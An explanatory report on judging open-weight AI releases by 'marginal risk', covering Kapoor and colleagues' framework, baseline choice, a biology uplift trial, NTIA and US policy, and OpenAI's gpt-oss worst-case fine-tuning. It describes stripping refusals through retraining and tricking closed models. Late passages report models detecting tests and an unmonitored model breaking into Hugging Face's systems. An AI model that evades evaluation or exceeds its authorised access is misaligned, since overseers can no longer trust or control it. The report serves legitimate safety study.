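Seger and colleagues warned in 2023 that some future models would be too dangerous to open. Whether this is true of a particular model depends partly on what criminals could already do without it. In the Stanford HAI paper of February 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and their co-authors proposed a way to assess this. They defined "marginal risk" as the extra danger of deliberate misuse that open models create, beyond that from closed models and older technology such as web search. They looked at seven kinds of misuse and found that nobody had properly assessed the marginal risk for most of them. Five months later, a US government agency relied on the same idea when it advised against restricting open weights.

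### What open weights change

Kapoor and colleagues listed five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones. Each can help honest users as well as criminals.

| Property | How it helps | How it can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Wider access | People who could never afford to train a model can use one | The developer cannot enforce limits on who uses it |
| Easier customisation | Users can adapt the model to their own language or trade | Users can remove its safety training |
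| Local use | Hospitals and banks can keep sensitive data on their own computers | A criminal needs no account that somebody could close |
| No recall | Scientists can repeat an experiment on the same model years later | The developer cannot withdraw a dangerous model |
| Weak monitoring | Users' requests stay private | The developer does not notice misuse |

Capability is not on the list, because a more capable model offers more opportunities for misuse whether it is open or closed.

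Kapoor and colleagues also noted limits to the benefits of open models. A small company that downloads Llama 2 avoids a training cost of about $6 million, but it still depends on the same few chip suppliers. Developers of open models see less of how people use them, which makes the models harder to improve.

They thought open models could make many products less likely to fail in the same way, since users customise the models differently. Products could still inherit flaws, as Tse and colleagues warned, because changing how a model behaves is easier than removing a flaw that nobody has noticed.

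### The six steps

The framework adapts threat modelling, a method that computer-security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. A complete assessment of one kind of misuse has six steps:

1. **Threat.** Describe who would misuse the model, what resources they have and what they would do.
2. **Existing risk.** Find out how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. **Existing defences.** Find out how well filters, laws and police already deal with it.
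4. **Evidence of added risk.** Show what open models add to the existing risk, or which defences they defeat.
5. **Ease of defending.** Judge whether people could improve the defences in response, perhaps with the help of AI.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** State what the conclusion takes for granted, such as how fast models will improve.

A model that accurately describes a dangerous virus adds little risk if the same description is on Wikipedia. If a model writes a persuasive phishing email, a mail filter may stop it just as it would stop one written by a person. In other cases, existing defences are too weak. Police who can cope with the current number of child abuse images may be unable to cope once people can generate new ones.

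Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that closed models are safe. Users can sometimes get around a closed model's restrictions with carefully worded prompts, and some companies let customers fine-tune their models, which can weaken the safeguards. A fair comparison of open and closed models has to account for how well the closed model's safeguards work in practice.

### Software flaws and intimate images

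"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" works through two examples in full, one of which is the use of AI to find security flaws in software. Attackers range from lone hackers to governments, and they already had automated tools for this, including free ones. They also have an advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. Defenders protect systems in several layers, search for flaws themselves, and pay outsiders who report them.

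Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to find software flaws. They also doubted that closed models would prevent such misuse, since defenders and attackers make similar requests. When they showed ChatGPT and the open Llama 2 code with a known flaw, both identified it. Defenders could use the same models, and researchers had already used language models to improve a popular tool for testing software. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low.

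Their other example was sexual images of real people, altered or generated without consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and later with face-swapping programs. One automated service on the messaging app Telegram had produced over 100,000 images of women. But open image generators made the problem considerably worse. Someone can fine-tune a model to produce images of a particular person, then share the model with people who have no technical skill. Several incidents had already caused clear harm.

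Kapoor and colleagues thought it was too late to stop the spread of the general models, some of which run on a phone. They thought it was feasible to act against versions tailored to this purpose and websites that distribute the images. Even so, they judged the marginal risk considerable and the defences weak.

Both examples involve the same five properties of open weights but lead to opposite conclusions, which is a good reason to assess each kind of misuse separately. Kapoor and colleagues complained that people often grouped different threats together as "cybersecurity", although writing malware, for instance, needs a separate analysis from finding flaws in software.

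Kapoor and colleagues' conclusion about software flaws has held up poorly. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, would invest in using them, and would not lose ground dramatically as models improved. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because it did not expect defenders to stay ahead without a head start. Because Kapoor and colleagues stated their assumptions, readers can see which part of the argument to revise.

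### How earlier studies scored

Kapoor and colleagues then chose one published study of each kind of misuse and checked which of the six steps it covered.

| Misuse | Steps covered fully | Covered partly | Missing | Evidence of added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised phishing | 1 | 2 | 3 | Missing |
| Cyberattacks | 0 | 3 | 3 | Missing |
| Disinformation | 2 | 2 | 2 | Missing |
| Biological weapons | 1 | 1 | 4 | Missing |
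| Voice-cloning fraud | 2 | 4 | 0 | Partial |
| Intimate images | 1 | 3 | 2 | Partial |
| Child abuse images | 6 | 0 | 0 | Full |

The study of biological weapons argued that open models could help untrained people obtain a virus that could cause a pandemic. It did not compare the models with information on the internet, or consider how people might get around a closed model's safeguards. The disinformation study showed that AI makes propaganda cheaper to write. But a propagandist also has to maintain fake accounts and keep them from being blocked, which probably costs more than the writing. OpenAI's experiments with GPT-2 had a similar gap.

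Only the study of child abuse images covered every step. It found that realistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the material on the forums it examined, so the existing problem was small. It then traced most of the generated images to the open model Stable Diffusion and described the new harms. For example, offenders could make new images of children who had already been abused, and people caught with real photographs could claim that a computer had made them.

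The cyberattack study was Seger and colleagues' paper, and the voice-cloning study was Ovadya and Whittlestone's 2019 paper. Neither set out to measure marginal risk. Seger and colleagues were mainly concerned with future models, for which nobody could yet have collected evidence of misuse. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that a study with a low score could still be right, but it could not by itself show that open models had increased the risk. When a study omits a step of the framework, the risk may still be large or small.

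### The choice of baseline

Kapoor and colleagues explained marginal risk in words, but it can also be written as a subtraction:

*marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm under the baseline*

Expected harm is the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all outcomes. The baseline is the situation without the release. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate expected harm with the release and at the baseline. Analysts break an attack into stages and estimate the numbers for each stage without language models, using historical rates, incident reports and expert advice. Then they estimate how language models would change those numbers.

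The answer depends heavily on the baseline. This table uses invented numbers for a case in which a developer releases a new open model and expected harm from one kind of misuse is then 145 units a year.

| Baseline | Expected harm under the baseline | Marginal risk of the release |
|---|---|---|
| Web search but no AI models | 100 | 45 |
| Web search and closed models | 130 | 15 |
| Web search, closed models and existing open models | 140 | 5 |
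| The same, with the new model available only through an API | 142 | 3 |

All four results are correct, but they measure different things. The 45 units are the total harm from AI models, most of which would remain if the developer cancelled the release. The 3 units are the harm the developer could prevent by offering an API instead of releasing the weights. A developer deciding about one model mainly needs the smaller figure, while a government deciding how to regulate all models also needs the larger one.

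GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists other possible baselines: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, and the company's own previous model. Two people who use the same evidence but different baselines can reach opposite conclusions about whether a release is dangerous. This is a practical problem. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed AI companies' safety policies and found that the companies did not consistently state which kind of baseline they used.

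*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms rather than as percentages, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Marginal risk can be negative if a release helps defenders more than it helps attackers.

### Small increases add up

A series of releases can each pass a test that compares them with the models already available, yet together do a lot of harm. For example, if no release may raise expected harm by more than 15%, five developers could each release a model that raises it by 10%, and all five would pass.

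| Release | Expected harm afterwards | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | – | – |
| First | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| Third | 133 | 10% | 33% |
| Fourth | 146 | 10% | 46% |
| Fifth | 161 | 10% | 61% |

Every release passes the test, but expected harm has risen by 61%. The baseline rises each time because each released model becomes part of the baseline for the next one. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* warns companies about this. The danger has become more pressing because, as GovAI found, some companies have begun to allow themselves weaker safeguards once a competitor has released a similar model with weak ones.

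A fixed baseline would solve this problem, since the second release would already fail at 21%. But the second developer would then have to hold back a model no more harmful than the first developer's, which everyone could still download. And the longer regulators kept the same baseline, the less it would resemble what criminals can use. Reporting both figures is better, because the increase over the previous release shows how much risk refusing the new one would prevent, and the increase over the original baseline shows whether the releases together have added too much.

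A similar problem arises when several developers take a risk at the same time. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the concept justifies unacceptable risks. It estimates that with three to ten leading developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A commenter disputed this arithmetic, but correcting it makes the objection stronger. If three developers each had an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 99.2%. Without one of them it would still be 96%, so each developer could truthfully say that it added only about three percentage points to the risk.

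In 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe had tried to prevent this kind of reasoning with their rule that researchers should not justify publication by saying that others will publish anyway. The marginal-risk framework does not strictly break the rule, because it lets a developer count models that others have already released, while the rule concerns releases that others have yet to decide on. But the difference disappears over a series of releases, because a rival's next model becomes part of the baseline as soon as it is released.

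Shevlane and Dafoe asked what would happen if the whole field made the same decision. Their question is a useful check on the 15% test, and the answer is 61% rather than 10%. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises the same concern about companies that include their competitors' expected systems in the baseline, since each might behave recklessly because it expects the others to. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that developers might have trouble coordinating their releases and that the framework would not solve this.

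### Thin evidence and rare disasters

Finding little evidence of marginal risk does not show that the risk is small. Kapoor and colleagues generally kept to this distinction and called for more research. But they also advised policymakers to consider further measures once researchers had reduced the uncertainty, and only if the marginal risk proved large enough. This advice puts the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. Seger and colleagues put it on developers, who would have to assess the danger before releasing a highly capable model.

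This disagreement is about what to do while the evidence is poor, and the six steps cannot settle it. Nobody can undo a release, which favours Seger and colleagues. But nobody can prove that a model is harmless either, so a government that insisted on proof would block useful models indefinitely. The sensible default depends on how bad the worst plausible outcome is, so society can wait and see with phishing but not with a pandemic.

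Waiting also produces the least information about pandemics. If an attack that would kill a million people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, and an open model doubles that chance, expected deaths rise from 100 to 200 a year. But the chance of seeing no attack in ten years falls only from 99.9% to 99.8%, so a decade without an attack would be almost no evidence about whether the release had doubled the danger.

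Historical rates do not help much with events that have rarely or never happened, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that there is no baseline for AI systems escaping human control. Kapoor and colleagues left such scenarios out as speculative. They also said that the framework covers only known kinds of misuse and does not weigh the risks of a release against its benefits or against the disadvantages of keeping the model closed. The framework is therefore useful for a decision about release but not sufficient on its own.

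### Trials with and without AI

Researchers can avoid part of this difficulty by measuring the steps that lead to a disaster. In an uplift study, they give one group an AI model and another only the baseline tools, then compare how well each does a task. The difference between the groups directly measures what AI adds.

Kapoor and colleagues cited two 2024 studies which found that language models did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. But information may not be the main obstacle, since laboratory work also takes manual skill and practice. Earlier trials in a real laboratory were short or had at most ten participants.

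Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reported the largest trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 of them access to both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 access to the internet only. The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received goals and safety training but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

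Together, their five tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. After a test of basic measuring skills, they had to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce particles of a virus that laboratories use to carry genes, and measure RNA. The main measure was how many completed the middle three tasks. Staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

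Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% versus 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also finished that task about six days sooner, and at almost every intermediate step, more of them got that far.

The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences and materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This suggests that watching laboratory work teaches things that a text answer does not.

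The small number of successes makes the main result hard to interpret. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 in 100 novices would succeed with the internet alone, about 14 would succeed with AI, with a plausible range from 7 to 26.

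The trial is therefore good evidence against a huge effect on novices but weak evidence against a moderate one. Its baseline was the internet, so it measured what AI adds to web search, not what open weights add to closed models. The companies' models ran without the separate filters that normally block dangerous requests, which made them somewhat more like an open model used without them.

Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst case. They supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. They also did not test trained biologists, who can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions. The models in the study date from mid-2025, and open-weight models have probably caught up with them since. The result is much weaker evidence about the stronger models of late 2026.

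### The NTIA report of July 2024

President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, called for a report on powerful models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, consulted the public and published its report on 30 July 2024. NTIA (2024) advised the government to monitor open models for emerging risks but not to restrict the weights of systems then available. In its press release, the agency said the government should refrain from "immediately" restricting them, which left room for restrictions later.

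NTIA took the concept of marginal risk from the previous months' debate. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended it in the consultation, as had Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and the Partnership on AI. Several supporters had a commercial interest in open models. GitHub, which hosts them, argued that the evidence of marginal risk did not justify government restrictions. But the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which studies biological threats, also recommended comparing open models with existing technology.

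NTIA applied the idea to benefits as well as risks. It counted a risk or benefit as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- It is greater for powerful models with open weights than for equally powerful closed models.
- It is greater for powerful AI models than for smaller models and other technology, such as search engines.
- It comes from future open models, beyond what people can already do with the ones available.

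These conditions are hard to meet. In the invented example with four baselines, AI models as a whole add 45 units of harm, but no more than 3 of those units meet all three conditions. The conditions suit a decision about restricting the next open model, since a restriction cannot prevent harm that would happen anyway, but they are a poor measure of how much danger society faces from AI. Applying them to benefits as well makes the comparison fairer, because a new open model that adds little risk beyond that of existing models may also add little benefit.

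NTIA warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another unsafe open model, and said the government should manage the risks of both open and closed models. But its three conditions do not reflect this warning. Under the third condition, a model exactly as dangerous as those already available has no marginal risk, however dangerous they all are.

NTIA also described a weakness in its own advice to monitor first. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might appear only after its release, when a restriction would come too late.

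This problem has two partial solutions. Governments can test closed models carefully, which may give them some months' warning, because closed models usually gain a dangerous ability before open ones do. Developers can also compare a model with existing ones before they release it, as OpenAI did for its open-weight models in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

### US policy in 2025

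President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order after returning to office in January 2025. The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July, kept the practical result of the NTIA report but gave different reasons. It said that the choice between open and closed release was "fundamentally up to the developer" and that the government should support open models because they help start-ups, academic researchers, and organisations with sensitive data. The government also wanted American open models to become standards around the world.

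NTIA advised against restricting open models because the evidence of marginal risk was weak, so strong evidence of danger would have been a reason to change that advice. In the Action Plan, the government kept NTIA's conclusion but dropped this condition. The plan's passage on open models mentions no risks and no evidence that would justify a restriction.

NTIA's role also changed. It had run the consultation under Biden, and would now bring people together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models, according to the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*.

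Other parts of the plan kept some monitoring. *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, reports that the plan called for national-security evaluations of AI through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. Steptoe described most of the plan's safety measures as guidance, standards and voluntary tests, although it expected some binding national-security rules to follow. Voluntary tests can produce the evidence that NTIA wanted, but a developer that expects a bad result has a reason to avoid them.

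### Few measurements by 2026

By January 2025, marginal risk was the usual way to discuss open models. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" that people should judge the risks of openness by this standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* was more guarded. It called marginal risk "one approach" and said that the effect of a release is hard to estimate because it depends on the context in which people use the model. It also warned that small increases in risk can add up to a large one, even if each looks acceptable.

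Researchers have been slow to produce the measurements that Kapoor and colleagues asked for. Tse and colleagues found in November 2026 that most evaluations still did not systematically compare open models with existing tools and closed models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also says it is unclear how much more risk open models pose than closed ones. Trials like Hong and colleagues' take months and many participants, so developers have already replaced the tested models by the time the results appear.

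Even a good comparison made at release can soon become outdated. Tse and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek's R1. If users can get around such a model's safeguards, its better reasoning makes misuse more practical, and later fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards further. Advanced models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a test may not reveal how they behave in ordinary use. Tse and colleagues want developers to agree on explicit triggers for new evaluations. They would require the most thorough testing, including an outside audit, for an open model that surpasses the best closed ones, because no existing model could serve as a baseline for measuring the risk it adds.

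## OpenAI's gpt-oss release of 2025 and marginal risk as a company's test

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. To help decide whether to release them, OpenAI used marginal risk, the same test NTIA had used to advise the US government. Its researchers made the larger model as dangerous as they could, then compared it with models that people could already use.

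After DeepSeek released R1, Altman said that OpenAI was on the wrong side of history about open source. Fortune (2025) reported that at the launch of gpt-oss he said OpenAI wanted "to get AI into the hands of the most people possible". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* that the company had "caved under various pressures". OpenAI probably gave up little with the release, because it did not release the weights of stronger models, such as o3.

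OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model has 117 billion parameters but fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and that the smaller one can run on a computer with 16 gigabytes. OpenAI acknowledged, as Seger and colleagues had argued, that attackers could retrain the models and that it could not revoke access.

### Making the model as dangerous as possible

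Developers of open models had usually reported how often a model refused dangerous requests. Refusal rates reveal little about a model that anyone can retrain, so OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* examined what an attacker could turn gpt-oss into and whether the result would be more capable than existing models.

OpenAI's researchers studied biology and hacking, two of the three areas that the company tracks for severe harm. They left out the third, AI that speeds up AI research, because gpt-oss was far from dangerous in that area and they doubted that a little extra training would change that.

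The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero and left it as capable as before. They then trained one copy further on biology and web searching, and another on hacking exercises. They published only a general description of the method and did not release the altered models.

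The most important comparison was with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below the "High" level of danger defined in its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model reaches High in biology if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. A model weaker than o3 should therefore be below High too.

The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of the four main biology tests and lower on the other three. On four further tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, it did about as well as o3 on average. It scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web access.

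OpenAI also compared the models with human experts.

| Biology test | Human score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Retrained gpt-oss scored higher |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | All models scored higher |
| Obscure practical knowledge | 63% (strong individual expert), 80% (experts' most common answers) | All models scored between the two |
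| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median), 54% (higher baseline) | All models scored lower |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% (strong individual expert) | All models scored lower |

The models had extensive knowledge but were worse than experts at working out why an experiment had failed. In a trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with AI did not clearly outperform novices without it, which also suggests that practical work is a large part of the difficulty.

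The extra training made much less difference to hacking. On professional-level contest problems, the retrained model scored three percentage points below o3. No model could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks without help. gpt-oss had not been refusing these tasks, so removing its refusals did not help. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach too early.

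An attacker can also retry after failing. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional problem to solve 75% of them. Someone breaking into a live system would risk detection long before that, but someone searching open-source code for flaws on a private computer could keep trying.

These results fall short of a true worst case because the researchers had fairly little training data, used simple tools, and did not try putting back the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out. But they also did not retrain the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with those.

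### The outside review

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review its method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent. For example, it added a test based on laboratory procedures not available online, so the model could not have seen the answers in training.

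METR (2025) described a narrow review in which OpenAI asked for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, but did not ask whether it should release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its public account. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft and published papers, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

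METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine of them, while METR's table adds up to eight. They disagreed more seriously about the definition of the High level. METR wanted OpenAI to publish the scores that would put a model at that level and explain why it had chosen them. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not reveal them.

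Outsiders need to know the thresholds because the choice of human baseline can change the result. On obscure practical knowledge, every model beat the 63% baseline but none reached the 80% one. METR also noted that o3 had already passed the expert baseline on three of four earlier biology tests. The exception, a test on errors in published procedures, could therefore largely decide whether a model counted as High. One recommendation was to drop this test because it represented real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying it gave a safety signal that the other tests did not.

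Unlike with GPT-2, OpenAI says it set a threshold for gpt-oss in advance, but outsiders cannot check whether the model came close to it or whether OpenAI applied it as planned.

METR also pointed out that an attacker could benefit from someone else's retraining. A biology company might spend far more on retraining gpt-oss for legitimate research than OpenAI assumed an attacker would, then publish the improved weights. A criminal could download them without paying for that work. OpenAI did not ask its reviewers to consider this case.

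### Which baseline carried the decision

OpenAI argued that the release added little risk because the model was below High and other open models were nearly as capable. The first reason mattered more under OpenAI's own rules, which require strong safeguards before it deploys a High model. Had gpt-oss reached High, OpenAI would have needed safeguards that survive retraining, and its researchers had just shown that retraining can remove a model's refusals.

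The second reason became stronger while OpenAI was still testing. At first it compared gpt-oss mainly with R1, then the best open model for biology. It added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 after two other Chinese developers released them, and concluded that these models were good enough that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Withholding gpt-oss would therefore have prevented less than before, even though the model itself had not become safer.

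Other baselines would have supported different conclusions.

| Baseline | What OpenAI found | What follows for the release |
|---|---|---|
| Tools available in 2021 | gpt-oss gives novices too little extra help to count as High | No special safeguards needed |
| o3 without its refusals | Retrained gpt-oss is weaker on most biology tests | Little added risk in biology |
| o3 as customers use it | Retrained gpt-oss is weaker at hacking; not compared for biology | Little added risk in hacking, but probably more in biology, where gpt-oss has no monitoring and an attacker can remove its refusals |
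| R1 alone | Retrained gpt-oss generally does better in biology | A modest advance for open models |
| R1, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 | At least one comes close on most biology tests | A small advance at most |

For biology, OpenAI's comparison used a non-public version of o3 that does not refuse dangerous requests. The researchers reasoned that attackers can trick the ordinary version or split a dangerous question into harmless parts. This choice favours release, because tricking a monitored model takes effort and attackers may lose their accounts.

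One recommendation was to test this more directly by measuring what someone could do with a closed model and an open one together, using the open one wherever the closed one refused. OpenAI declined because most of its test questions are harmless substitutes for dangerous ones. Closed models answer them anyway, so the result would have revealed little about real attacks. That objection is fair, but it also means OpenAI's tests could not show how much protection its closed models' safeguards provide.

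The researchers acknowledged that they had treated test scores as the only difference between models. Cost and convenience also affect who can misuse a model. A model that fits on a single GPU may be useful to attackers who could not run a larger one with the same score.

### What a rival's release permits

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other companies' models to decide whether to publish it. The *Preparedness Framework* also covers a case with higher stakes, in which a rival releases a model at High or the more severe level, Critical, without safeguards like OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may reduce the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It attaches three conditions:

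- OpenAI judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and shares information to support this claim.

The argument for the clause is that safeguards on one model prevent little harm if criminals can use an equally capable model instead. The safeguards would still inconvenience honest users, such as the biologists whose questions Claude Fable 5 refused to answer. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI published it in April 2025.

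Critics of such clauses worry that each release lowers the safety standard for the next, as in the earlier example of five releases that each pass a 15% test. OpenAI answers this worry with its third condition, which it says is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". If every company followed the condition, standards could not keep falling, because no company would go below those of the least careful developer.

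But the least careful developer would then set the level of safeguards for everyone. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's block 50%. OpenAI could drop to 60% and still be more protective. If the rival has released open weights, attackers can remove its safeguards, and almost anything OpenAI does would be more protective. The condition about overall risk might rule out such a drop, but OpenAI itself decides whether that condition is met.

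OpenAI can also take rivals into account without meeting the three conditions. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", among other things, when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce how much this affected a decision.

OpenAI uses a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous in biology. It compares the help a model gives with biological weapons to the help available from 2021 tools, regardless of how many capable models other companies have released since. However, OpenAI may use a moving baseline to decide how much protection a model needs.

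The gpt-oss researchers also wrote that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because the baseline for marginal risk moves and a series of open releases could reach High or Critical "even without any clear step change improvements".

Other companies have said that their safeguards may depend on what rivals do. In its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because its contribution to the risk would be small. It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that its safeguards would protect society only if other developers adopted similar ones, and that its adoption of them might depend on whether others did.

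These replies are right that a company acting alone can achieve only a limited amount, but they are weaker on who decides that the situation has changed. A company that has fallen behind a less careful rival has a commercial reason to conclude that its safeguards no longer help.

In 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers catastrophes that kill more than 50 people or cost over $1 billion, a much lower threshold than the thousands of deaths or serious injuries in the *Preparedness Framework*. It keeps the 2021 baseline for biological and chemical weapons, but for hacking it places a model in the lowest tier if the model's help is equivalent to "publicly available resources". If those resources include open-weight models, each new open-weight release raises the baseline for hacking.

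In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had concluded that Astra, a model in development, might be at the framework's Critical level for hacking, and another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face's systems during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring that second model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

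In 2025, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra*, which still linked to the April 2025 version. A year earlier, its researchers had found that every model they evaluated was well below High for hacking. A safety case for open weights that depends on a model's limited ability may therefore soon stop applying to its successors.

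### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The gpt-oss researchers expected that even small open models might eventually reach the High capability threshold, and said that releasing them safely would then require new methods. One approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data. An attacker would then have to teach the model the subject, rather than just undo the refusal training that makes a model withhold what it knows.

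OpenAI removed some hazardous text, especially about biological weapons, from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of several kinds of biology data. To see whether the halving had worked, its researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. After they trained both models to stop refusing requests, the two did about equally well on biology.

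This is weak evidence against filtering, because a fact that appeared in 1,000 documents before the halving would still appear in about 500. The two models also differed in other ways, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of the data.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a better-controlled experiment by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. To filter the data, they used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents, then a classifier to choose which of those to discard.

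The researchers attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the subject filtered out of their training data, using up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models showed substantial resistance, outperforming existing protections added after training by more than a factor of ten. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

The result is encouraging, but the attack was small compared with those in the gpt-oss study. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, so this attack took about 12 billion billion calculations, which one modern GPU can do in less than a day. Finding the text may be harder, since 300 million tokens is about 2,000 books' worth. An attacker with the budget OpenAI assumed could buy far more computing, and the experiment does not show how much more training would defeat the filtering.

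Filtering's most serious limitation is that a model that doesn't remember dangerous information can still use it when somebody provides it, for example through a search tool. The model can still understand a document and explain it to a novice. Web access was one of the main reasons the retrained gpt-oss improved at biology.

Filtering training data is also less promising as a defense against hacking. gpt-oss failed at hacking mainly because it planned poorly and lacked persistence, and developers want to improve both abilities for ordinary work. They could remove descriptions of particular attacks, but a model needs much of the same knowledge to write and repair software as to break into it.

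In 2022, Shevlane doubted that controls could hold on a user's own machine. The gpt-oss study supports this doubt for refusals, which OpenAI's researchers removed almost completely. *Deep Ignorance* is the better counterexample, because the knowledge filtered out of its models' training data takes a lot of further training to restore. But filtering withholds that knowledge from everyone who downloads the model, vaccine researchers as well as terrorists. A developer that hosts a model can give the researchers a version with the knowledge and refuse the terrorists an account.

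## The 2026 dispute over Chinese open-weight models

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. R1 showed that China was not as far behind the United States as most people had thought. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese start-ups learned from the attention R1 received that open release helps them find investors and staff. Alibaba, Z.AI and Moonshot AI kept releasing strong open models, and by 2026 most of the best ones were Chinese.

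Earlier arguments about release mostly concerned Western developers, whom critics could hope to persuade and governments could regulate. US officials had much less influence over Chinese companies, so in 2026 they argued mainly about whether to stop Americans from using models those companies had already released.

### Kimi K3 and the threat of a ban

The Trump administration had considered several restrictions in 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department considered adding Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List, which would in effect have cut off unlicensed American access to them. It also circulated draft rules against Chinese open models under its supply-chain powers. The White House considered letting American companies host these models only if the companies guaranteed security and accepted liability for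 any breach. Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation stopped all these plans, but some of those officials had left the government by the summer of 2026.

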